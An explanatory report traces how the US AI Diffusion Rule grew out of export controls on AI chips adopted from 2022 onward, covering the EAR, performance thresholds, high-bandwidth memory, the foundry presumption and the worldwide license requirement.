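# The legal origins of the US AI Diffusion Rule in earlier chip export controls

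## How US export licensing works and what the October 2022 rule controlled

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that by default required a government license to send advanced artificial intelligence chips from the United States to any other country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods, published it on January 15, 2025, as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (BIS, 2025). BIS never enforced it, and a later BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded it that November.

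Many of the legal mechanisms in the AI Diffusion Rule predated it. BIS put the main ones in place in October 2022, when it first wrote controls for AI chips going to China, and revised them in October 2023 and December 2024. They are hard to follow without knowing what a license requirement consists of.

### The parts of a license requirement

BIS controls exports under a single set of regulations, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), found in parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Every chip rule discussed here amends the EAR. The regulations mostly cover "dual-use" items, meaning commercial goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. The Arms Export Control Act covers weapons and is one of several separate authorities listed in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021).

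An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR." Anything physically in the United States is, and so is anything of US origin, anywhere in the world. A foreign-made item outside the country is subject to the EAR only if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content or falls under a foreign direct product rule (explained below). An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a license. An office chair in an Ohio warehouse, for example, can be exported almost anywhere without one.

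The next step is to classify the item using the Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive items into entries, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the "3" stands for electronics and the "A" for physical goods. Related software is listed under 3D and related technology, such as design and production know-how, under 3E. Each entry also gives "reasons for control", such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism, which help determine which countries the controls apply to. Items not on the list are classified as EAR99.

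Something about the transaction, beyond the item's classification, must trigger a license requirement. A destination control depends on where the item is going. An end-user control depends on who receives it, wherever they are. The best-known example is the Entity List, which the D.C. Circuit (2022), in a case about FedEx, described as naming parties that may receive exports only under a Commerce license. An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with the item, such as build a supercomputer. Each trigger operates independently, so a chip that needs no license for a country in general may need one for a particular university there.

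If a trigger applies, the exporter can look for a license exception, which allows shipment without a license if the transaction meets stated conditions. If no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS for a license, and the chance of approval depends on the review policy. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, BIS denies the application unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. A license requirement with a favorable review policy therefore mostly adds paperwork, while the same requirement with a presumption of denial is close to a ban.

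Several of these steps use Country Groups, which are lists in a supplement to part 740 of the EAR that sort countries by trust or risk. A country can appear in more than one group. Groups A:5 and A:6 list allies and other partners. Group D lists countries of concern under separate headings, with D:5 covering arms-embargoed countries. D:5 includes China, which for export control purposes includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains. Group E covers state sponsors of terrorism and embargoed countries. A Country Group has an effect only when a provision refers to it. BIS can use one to set a license requirement, limit an exception, or soften the review policy for companies from friendly countries.

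### A chip designed in the United States and made in Taiwan

The main difficulty in controlling AI chips is jurisdiction, because American companies design most of them and factories in Taiwan make them. Suppose a California company designs a processor with American design software and sends the layout to a Taiwanese foundry, a factory that makes chips under contract. The foundry makes the chip partly with equipment derived from US technology, and a distributor then ships it from Taipei to Shanghai. The chip has never been in the United States, so a control that covered only goods leaving American ports would not apply to it.

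A foreign direct product rule closes that gap. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote one for advanced computing, at section 734.9(h) of the EAR. The rule covers a foreign-made chip only if it meets both a product test and a destination test.

To meet the product test, a chip must fall under 3A090 or match that entry's performance. It must also meet one of two conditions on how it was made. The first is that the chip is the direct product of certain US-controlled software or technology, which BIS identified by listing 19 ECCNs. The second is that it was made by a plant outside the United States, or by a major component of one, that is itself the direct product of such US software or technology. In the example, the design software could satisfy the first condition and the foundry's equipment the second.

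The destination test is met if someone in the transaction has "knowledge" that the chip is going to China, or into a computer or other equipment going there. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a distributor cannot avoid the rule by not asking where the chip is going. The shipment to Shanghai is therefore subject to the EAR and needs a US license, even if the seller and the factory are both Taiwanese. The same chip shipped to Osaka for use in Japan would have been outside this rule in 2022.

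BIS recognized that a company in the middle of a supply chain may not know how a chip was designed. It published a model certificate that suppliers can sign to state that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to China. The certificate is optional, and BIS warned that holding one does not complete a company's due diligence.

### Why BIS can act first and take comments later

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule becomes binding, and it lets injured parties go to court. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions carried out under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS's main source of authority, from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review, with two exceptions set out elsewhere in Title 50. Congress still requires the President to notify one Senate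 committee and one House committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR, and to explain it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue interim final rules, which take legal effect when issued, and collect public comments afterwards. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect on October 7, six days before the rule was published in the Federal Register, and the public had until December 12 to comment. According to BIS, the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it was published.

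In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also cited the APA's own exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. Section 1758 of the 2018 Act, on emerging and foundational technologies, does call for notice and comment, however. BIS chose not to use that section for its new controls on chipmaking equipment, citing urgency.

Courts offer little help to a company that objects. Three months before the chip rule, a federal appeals court decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* in an opinion by Katsas (2022). The owner of a spinning mill in Xinjiang had sued after the Commerce Department put the mill on the Entity List over forced labor. The company argued that the provision on listing foreign parties refers to threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and that human rights appear only in another part of the Act.

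That looks like a respectable reading of the statute, but it failed because the company could not use the APA. The company instead had to show that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, by plainly exceeding its authority and breaking a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. Katsas repeated an earlier opinion's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". He found no clear prohibition because the Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce take any other necessary action that the law does not forbid. The court gave the department further deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security.

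The decision upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction and concerned the listing of one company, so it did not rule on chip controls. But the same standard would apply to a challenge to those controls. A chipmaker might argue that foreign direct product rules extend American jurisdiction further than Congress intended, citing the Act's policy statement, which favors limiting unilateral controls. That statement, however, falls well short of a specific prohibition.

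### What the October 2022 rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the October 2022 rule (87 Fed. Reg. 62186) by citing China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design (including nuclear weapons) and surveillance. BIS argued that exporters struggle to tell which items will end up in restricted uses because China deliberately mixes civilian and military research. That argument favors basing controls on the chip and its destination rather than on knowledge of the final customer.

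BIS created two entries on the Commerce Control List. ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. A whole server is therefore controlled if it contains even one chip above the limit. BIS also controlled products that match these performance levels but are classified under another entry, for instance because they have encryption features. Otherwise, a secondary feature could have exempted a powerful chip.

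A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both halves of a two-part test:

- Interconnect bandwidth: the chip has, or can be programmed to have, a total two-way transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, not counting volatile memory.
- Processing performance: the bit length of each operation, multiplied by the number of operations in trillions per second (TOPS), comes to 4,800 or more.

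Multiplying by bit length makes operation rates comparable across numbers of different lengths. Chips can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so a count of operations alone would overstate the performance of a chip that works in 8-bit numbers. In an example BIS gave, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest product counts. The calculation uses the highest theoretical rate that the manufacturer advertises, but excludes the "sparse" figures that chipmakers quote for calculations that skip zeros.

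The bandwidth half concerns how well chips work in groups. Developers train large AI models on many processors that constantly exchange intermediate results, so a fast chip with slow links spends more of its time idle. The exclusion for volatile memory fits this purpose, since traffic between a processor and its own working memory has little bearing on how well it works with other processors.

The new license requirement was a regional stability control that applied only to China. From October 21, 2022, a 3A090 or 4A090 item needed a license for export from the United States to China, reexport there from a third country, or transfer between parties inside China. An older anti-terrorism control covered Iran, Syria and North Korea. BIS called the new control unilateral and said it would substitute a multilateral one if an international export control regime adopted the same limits. In January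 2023, BIS extended the control to Macau, which the EAR treat separately from China and which offered an obvious way to avoid the control.

The October 2022 rule's geographic reach was narrow by later standards. BIS used Country Groups only in peripheral provisions, and the core license requirement depended on the place of delivery. The new destination control therefore did not stop a Chinese company from receiving the chips at a data center it ran in Singapore. BIS did not add a test based on the buyer's headquarters until October 2023.

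For China, the rule left exporters only three license exceptions, which covered servicing and replacement parts, shipments by or to the US government, and certain software such as updates. The servicing and software exceptions supported equipment already lawfully in place and did not allow purchases of new chips. License applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS promised case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to plants in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or in an A:5 or A:6 country, but not for chips. It expected the new chip controls to generate about 1,600 extra license applications a year.

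The rule included a temporary general license to protect manufacturing. Until April 7, 2023, companies from outside the higher-risk Country Groups could keep assembling, testing and distributing controlled chips in China if the final customers were elsewhere.

BIS also covered the situation where a Chinese company designs an advanced chip and sends the design to a foreign foundry. The rule required a license to send production technology for a 3A090 chip from China to any destination if a company headquartered in China had developed the technology using software subject to the EAR. A foundry that received such a design without the license could not lawfully make the chip. BIS cited past cases in which Chinese-designed chips had made their way back to the Chinese military. The location of a company's headquarters therefore already affected licensing in 2022, but only for designs leaving China.

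Other provisions backed up the destination control. BIS widened the range of foreign-made products that required a license for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. A new end-use control covered supercomputers in China, which BIS defined as systems with a computing capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. This control applied even to chips well below the 3A090 thresholds, and no license exceptions were available.

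### The A100 and the A800

Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI processor from 2020, only just met both thresholds, so exporting it to China required a license. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. Multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992, about 4 percent above the threshold. The 8-bit figure, 624 trillion, gives the same product when multiplied by 8. The A100's NVLink connection to other processors carries 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold.

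By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It had the same processing performance, 4,992, but Nvidia had cut the NVLink rate to 400 gigabytes per second. The chip's ordinary connection to its host computer added another 64, for a total of 464, well below the limit of 600. The definition also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher rate, so the cut had to be permanent. Nvidia said that users could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

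The A800 was therefore outside 3A090 and its new destination control, but it was still subject to the EAR. BIS had created a lower tier, 3A991.p, for chips that reach 8 TOPS or 150 gigabytes per second, and the A800 easily exceeded both thresholds. That tier carried only anti-terrorism controls, which do not cover China. Exporters could therefore sell A800s to an ordinary Chinese internet company without a license, but they still needed one to send the chips to any of the 28 listed organizations or, knowingly, to a Chinese supercomputer project.

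Nvidia complied with the rule by slowing the links between chips, because BIS's definition covered only chips that met both a performance threshold and a bandwidth threshold. Slower links make a large training cluster less efficient, but each chip calculated as fast as before. In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth test and began using total processing performance (TPP), which measures speed, and performance density, which relates speed to chip area.

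### The rules by date

| Published | Federal Register citation | Main change for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 13, 2022 | 87 FR 62186 | Creates 3A090 and 4A090 and requires a license for China |
| January 18, 2023 | 88 FR 2821 | Extends the 2022 controls to Macau |
| October 25, 2023 | 88 FR 73458 | Adopts TPP and performance density, and reaches more countries and buyers |
| December 5, 2024 | 89 FR 96790 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside AI processors |
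| January 15, 2025 | 90 FR 4544 | AI Diffusion Rule: makes the license requirement worldwide |
| January 16, 2025 | 90 FR 5298 | Foundry rule: sets due diligence duties for makers of advanced chips |
| November 19, 2026 | Document 2026-23529 | Rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts remote access to chips |

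## Which chips are controlled: performance thresholds, high-bandwidth memory and the foundry presumption

The AI Diffusion Rule used the existing definitions of advanced chips in ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, as BIS had rewritten them in 2023 and 2024, and mainly changed where those chips could go without a license. To determine whether the worldwide license requirement covered a processor, exporters used a calculation they had already been doing for more than a year.

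### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed interconnect bandwidth from the definition of a controlled chip. The reason was already fairly clear from the A800, a chip outside the 2022 limits. BIS later wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it had learned that some such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones.

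BIS replaced the old test with two measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a processor does when it trains or runs a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Advertised figures in TOPS or teraflops usually include this doubling already, so an exporter who starts from one only needs to multiply it by the bit length. For most chips the result is the same as under the 2022 formula. BIS changed the wording because commenters had pointed out that operations could be counted in several ways.

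The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable die area covers the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing) made on a process with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use for advanced chips. BIS uses performance density as well as TPP because a buyer could otherwise replace one large controlled chip with several small ones, each below the TPP limit but with the same performance for its size.

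Together the two measures define the two paragraphs of 3A090 that cover processors. A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its density; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It falls under 3A090.b, the less powerful tier, if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92; or
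- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

The worldwide license requirement of January 2025 applied only to ".a" items. Chips under ".b" still needed a license for export to the countries on the 2023 list, but not elsewhere.

BIS also revised the 2022 catch-all for equally powerful products classified under other entries. Exporters had complained that their compliance systems could not handle an item that was in effect in two entries at once, so BIS identified nine entries where the overlap occurs and added a ".z" paragraph to each. A server with encryption features, for instance, may be a 5A002.z item. BIS confirmed that 4A090 is for general-purpose computers and does not cover products such as a DNA sequencing appliance.

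### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia's H100, which it introduced in 2022, was for some time the standard chip for training large AI models. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the version used in large servers, but that figure assumes sparsity. Without it the rate is half as high, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit in 3A090.a, so there is no need to look at density. (It is about 19.4, on a die of 814 square millimeters.)

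The H20 is the chip Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, and it uses the same large die with much of the processing capacity switched off. Dividing 2,368 by 814 gives a density of about 2.9. The chip has to be checked against all four tests:

- It fails the first test in .a, since 2,368 is below 4,800.
- It fails the second, since its density is below 5.92.
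- It fails the first test in .b, which starts at a TPP of 2,400. The H20 misses it by 32.
- It fails the second test in .b, since its density is below 3.2.

The H20 therefore falls under neither paragraph. It is only 32 points below a threshold, which is almost certainly deliberate. Its unused silicon also helps keep it outside the controls, because that silicon counts toward the die area and so lowers the chip's performance density.

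The same calculation for some other Nvidia chips shows what each test does. The figures are rounded and exclude sparsity.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a, through density |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither paragraph |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, but not for data centers |

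The A800 lost its exemption when the rules stopped counting interconnect bandwidth. The L4 is slower than the H20, but it is small enough that a buyer could pack many of them into a data center.

TPP does not account for memory. The H20's memory moves about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed is often the bottleneck when running a trained model rather than training one, so the H20 was more useful to Chinese customers than one would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send China the H20, or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The letter restored, for one company, a kind of test that BIS had removed from the general rule eighteen months earlier. That summer, the government agreed to grant licenses. BIS can also change its review policy without reclassifying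 a chip, as it did for certain more powerful chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

### Chips not meant for data centers

Gaming cards do much the same arithmetic as AI processors, so a rule based only on speed would have caught a growing number of them. BIS added a note to 3A090 that excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers. As a result, the density test does not apply to ordinary consumer chips.

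A consumer chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more is controlled under 3A090.a, but it may qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which BIS created in the same rule. To ship to China under the exception, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS, which then has 25 calendar days to object. The exception also covers 3A090.b chips for data centers, but not 3A090.a chips for data centers or any chip for a military buyer.

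The RTX 4090, a gaming card, was over the limit by about 10 percent. Nvidia soon sold a slightly slower version in China, the RTX 4090 D, whose TPP of about 4,700 put it outside the entry altogether.

Whether the note applies depends on what the maker designs and advertises the chip for. Gaming cards keep their classification even if a buyer fills a room with them and uses them for AI.

### High-bandwidth memory

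An AI processor needs a constant supply of data, so its memory sits right beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies with a very wide connection to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A Chinese company that had its processors made at home would still have had to buy the memory from one of them.

In December 2024 BIS added paragraph 3A090.c, which controls high-bandwidth memory. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), this memory provides the capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models and supercomputers need. Exporters had to comply from December 31, 2024. The control also covers memory made in Korea with US technology, through the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

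BIS controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a memory bandwidth density above 2. This density is bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the package or stack in square millimeters. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, transfers 819 gigabytes per second over roughly 120 square millimeters, giving a density of nearly 7. BIS set the limit low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production. Dividing by area also prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the control with a smaller stack, much as performance density does for processors.

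License Exception HBM permits some exports of older memory. It covers stacks with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, and only when the chip's designer buys the memory directly and has it sent to the site that will package it with the chip. Legitimate designers can therefore have their chips packaged in China, but traders cannot use the exception to buy memory for resale.

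Once a packaging firm has joined the memory to a processor, 3A090.c no longer applies, provided that processing is the package's main function. The exporter instead classifies the whole package by its processor, so an H100 is a 3A090.a item, memory included. The H20 also carries HBM3, but its processor fell under neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b. For the first months of 2025, a Chinese company therefore needed a license to receive a single loose stack of HBM3 but could buy six stacks attached to an H20 without one. I would not quite call this an oversight, since memory soldered into a finished product is very hard to reuse. But it meant that the new control restricted Chinese chipmakers' access to HBM while Chinese AI companies could still buy it in H20s.

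The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement also excluded HBM shipped separately from a processor. BIS described the requirement as covering 3A090.a, 4A090.a and the related .z items, while HBM was in 3A090.c. A Korean manufacturer could therefore keep sending HBM to a packaging plant in Taiwan without a license, but needed one to ship it to China. Had the requirement covered all of 3A090, a single processor could have needed one license to ship its memory to the packaging plant and another to export the finished product.

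### Why BIS stopped relying on what designers told foundries

Applying any of these tests requires knowing how fast the chip is. The designer knows this, but the foundry that makes the chip may not, because it receives a layout file, and working out a chip's performance from the layout is difficult. BIS noted that some contracts prohibit foundries from analyzing the design.

In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor sold by the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC could not lawfully make such chips for it. TSMC traced a matching order to Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

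In 2023, BIS had given foundries a warning sign for this situation. If a product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry was to treat it as probably controlled and investigate. BIS conceded in January 2025 that this had not worked well enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 limits, and the warning sign did not cover them. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package them into a more powerful product.

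### How the presumption works

The foundry rule, published the day after the AI Diffusion Rule, reversed the burden of proof by adding a four-step note to 3A090.a.

1. The foundry looks at its own production process. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains, an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" is a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors.
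2. If the chip qualifies, the foundry must presume that it is a 3A090.a item and that its designer intended it for data centers. The second half of the presumption blocks the exceptions for consumer chips.
3. The foundry or packaging firm therefore needs a license wherever 3A090.a items need one, even if the customer says that the chip is far too slow to be controlled.
4. It can avoid this by rebutting the presumption in one of three ways: through the identity of the designer, through its own transistor count, or through a count by a packaging firm that BIS trusts.

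The first step covers many harmless products. A modern phone processor is an applicable advanced logic chip, and so are many chips for cars and network equipment. BIS accepted that the rule potentially covered a "substantial number of low-risk transactions", and this breadth makes the rebuttals very important in practice.

The presumption is easiest to rebut when the chip comes from an approved designer. BIS began with a list of 33 companies, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Sony. Others can apply to a committee of US agencies, which considers their export record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

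An authorized designer has not been through that review. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also agree to give the foundry information that the foundry sends to BIS each quarter. The foundry also fills in a vetting form, with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

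This status was meant to be temporary. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the original rule treated any designer that met the conditions as authorized until April 13, 2026. After that, a designer would also have to apply for approval, and would keep the status for only 180 days after applying. Six days before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

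A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, can rebut the presumption by confirming that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It can calculate the count without opening the design file, by multiplying its process's transistor density by the area of each die and adding up the results. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of 200 square millimeters counts as 20 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two of those dies in one package count as 40 billion, so splitting a large chip into smaller dies doesn't avoid the limit. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

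Often a separate company packages the chip, so the foundry never sees the finished product. An approved packaging firm can then confirm the same count. BIS's first list of approved firms had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE and Samsung, as well as TSMC and Intel, which also run foundries.

Thirty billion transistors is a sensible threshold, though it is a proxy for performance. Nvidia's L4, one of the smaller chips under 3A090.a, has about 36 billion and would exceed today's limit. It would pass in 2029, under the higher limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Passing would remove only the presumption that the L4 is controlled. It would remain a 3A090.a item, as does any chip that meets the TPP or performance density limits.

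### The link to the worldwide requirement

A presumption about classification has an effect only if the classification triggers a license requirement. If BIS had published the foundry rule alone, with licenses needed only for the countries on the 2023 list, a front company in a country off that list could have ordered chips for delivery there. The foundry could have shipped them without a license, even while presuming they were 3A090.a items. The AI Diffusion Rule closed this gap by requiring licenses worldwide for .a items. It also created license exceptions for allied countries and for chip manufacturing. A day later, the foundry rule limited both exceptions, for .a chips, to chips from approved or authorized designers.

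The two rules had different compliance dates, May 15, 2025 for the general worldwide requirement and January 31 for the foundry requirement. Because both relied on the same paragraph of the EAR, it was hard to tell from the text whether an H100 going to Brazil in February already needed a license. A correction by BIS (2025), published on February 14, separated the two cases. Chips covered by the foundry presumption needed a license worldwide from January 31. For other 3A090.a items, the existing requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 continued to apply, so an H100 could still go to Brazil without a license for the time being.

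SIA (2025), a submission by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip trade body, raised comments and questions about individual foundry provisions and the earlier chip rules. The industry had made its broader objections to the 2022 controls. BIS recorded commenters' warnings that smaller firms would refuse lawful business because they could not follow the rules, and that foreign manufacturers would design American technology out of their products to escape US jurisdiction. BIS disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand the controls. The complaint about smaller firms seems to me stronger against the foundry rule than it was in 2022, because a small designer of an ordinary chip now has to satisfy another company's compliance department before it can get its own product back.

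### Fewer ways to rebut from November 2026

The November 2026 rule kept the presumption but made it harder to rebut for designers in places where advanced chips need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where they are located or where their ultimate parent is headquartered.

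*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade press article, reports that a designer cannot use the two transistor-count routes if it or its ultimate parent is in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer is left with only the route through its own status. The concern is that a Chinese-owned front company in Southeast Asia could divide an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

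In practice, a company headquartered in Singapore needs approval, because Singapore is in neither Group A:1 nor A:5 and the company therefore cannot be an authorized designer. Even if it designs a 12-nanometer networking chip with far fewer than 30 billion transistors, it must now get onto BIS's list, or its foundry will need a license to send the chips to Singapore. According to 이, small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the counting routes. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are Korean, and they stand to lose some of that work.

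## From a list of countries to a worldwide license requirement

The license requirement that BIS introduced in 2022 applied only to China. In 2023, BIS extended it to a longer list of countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, and in January 2025 to the whole world.

### The two extensions of October 2023

In October 2023 BIS extended the destination control to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. D:1 lists countries of national security concern, such as Vietnam. D:4 lists countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Israel is in D:4 too, but the control did not cover it because it is also in A:6.

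BIS reviewed license applications for the longer list of countries under two policies. It applied a presumption of denial to Macau and the D:5 countries. It applied a presumption of approval to the other listed countries, unless the buyer was a company from Macau or a D:5 country. For the Gulf, the requirement therefore mainly gave BIS a chance to examine orders before the chips shipped.

The other extension was the headquarters test. BIS placed it in § 744.23 of the EAR, apart from the destination controls in § 742.6, because it is an end-user control. An exporter needed a license to send an advanced chip anywhere if it knew that the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent, was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the rules by taking delivery at its own data center in Singapore. It could still rent computing time from a Malaysian cloud company that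 owned the same chips, because the test applied to whoever received the hardware.

### Pre-approved data centers

Under the 2023 list, a data center in the UAE needed licenses for its chips even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no objection to the project. In October 2024, BIS opened its Validated End User program to data centers. Since 2007, the program had let vetted companies receive certain goods without a license for each shipment. A data center outside the D:5 countries could now apply for the same status if it accepted security conditions. In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS presented this program as a way to spread AI computing safely, and it built much of the new rule around the program.

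### The AI Diffusion Rule, element by element

| Element | Place in the EAR | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of ".a" chips | 3A090.a, 4A090.a | October 2023 rule | Inherited |
| Presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau | § 742.6(b)(10) | 2022 and 2023 rules | Inherited |
| Destination control | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) | 2022 and 2023 rules | Adapted: now worldwide |
| Headquarters test | Exceptions and review policy | § 744.23, October 2023 | Adapted |
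| Foreign direct product rule for chips | § 734.9(h)(2)(i) | October 2022 rule | Adapted: now worldwide |
| Manufacturing exception | § 740.28 | Temporary general license | Adapted |
| Data center validated end users | § 748.15 | October 2024 rule | Adapted: split in two, with limits |
| Trusted-country exception | § 740.27 | None | New |
| Small-order exception | § 740.29 | None | New |
| Country allocations | § 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(B) | None | New |
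| Control on model weights | 4E091, § 734.9(l) | None | New |

BIS made the central change by splitting one paragraph of § 742.6, which appears in the eCFR as *Regional stability*. Subparagraph (A) requires a license for .a items going "to or within any destination worldwide", while subparagraph (B) keeps the 2023 list of countries for the less powerful .b items.

Because .a chips now needed a license for every destination, the headquarters test no longer had to trigger the requirement. It instead determined which exceptions a buyer could use and how BIS would review an application. *The Parting Blow*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, noted that the old test in § 744.23 still mattered for everything else in the two entries. For example, a .b chip going to Singapore needed a license if the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not if it was a Singaporean company.

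A worldwide license requirement would have achieved little without a matching change in jurisdiction, because the H100 is made in Taiwan. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The new wording, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, covers items "destined to any location worldwide". A chip shipped from Taipei to Osaka for use in Japan, which had been outside the 2022 rule, was now subject to the EAR. The law firm Covington distinguishes this change from the foundry rule, which BIS issued a day later. The foundry rule widened a different foreign direct product rule, one tied to certain companies on the Entity List, to cover goods going to advanced chip factories in Macau and the D:5 countries.

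### Who could still buy without a license

BIS described the result as a license requirement with several ways around it. The widest was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for the United States and 18 trusted countries. These were the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Italy, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The buyer and its ultimate headquarters both had to be in listed countries. The buyer also had to certify that, without BIS's permission, it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the list or rent those companies enough computing power to train a controlled AI model.

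The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* covered small orders. Each calendar year, a buyer outside Macau and the D:5 countries could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,699 H100s at a TPP of 15,832 each. All companies under one ultimate parent shared this limit, however many suppliers they used, and a company whose parent was in Macau or a D:5 country was ineligible. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor.

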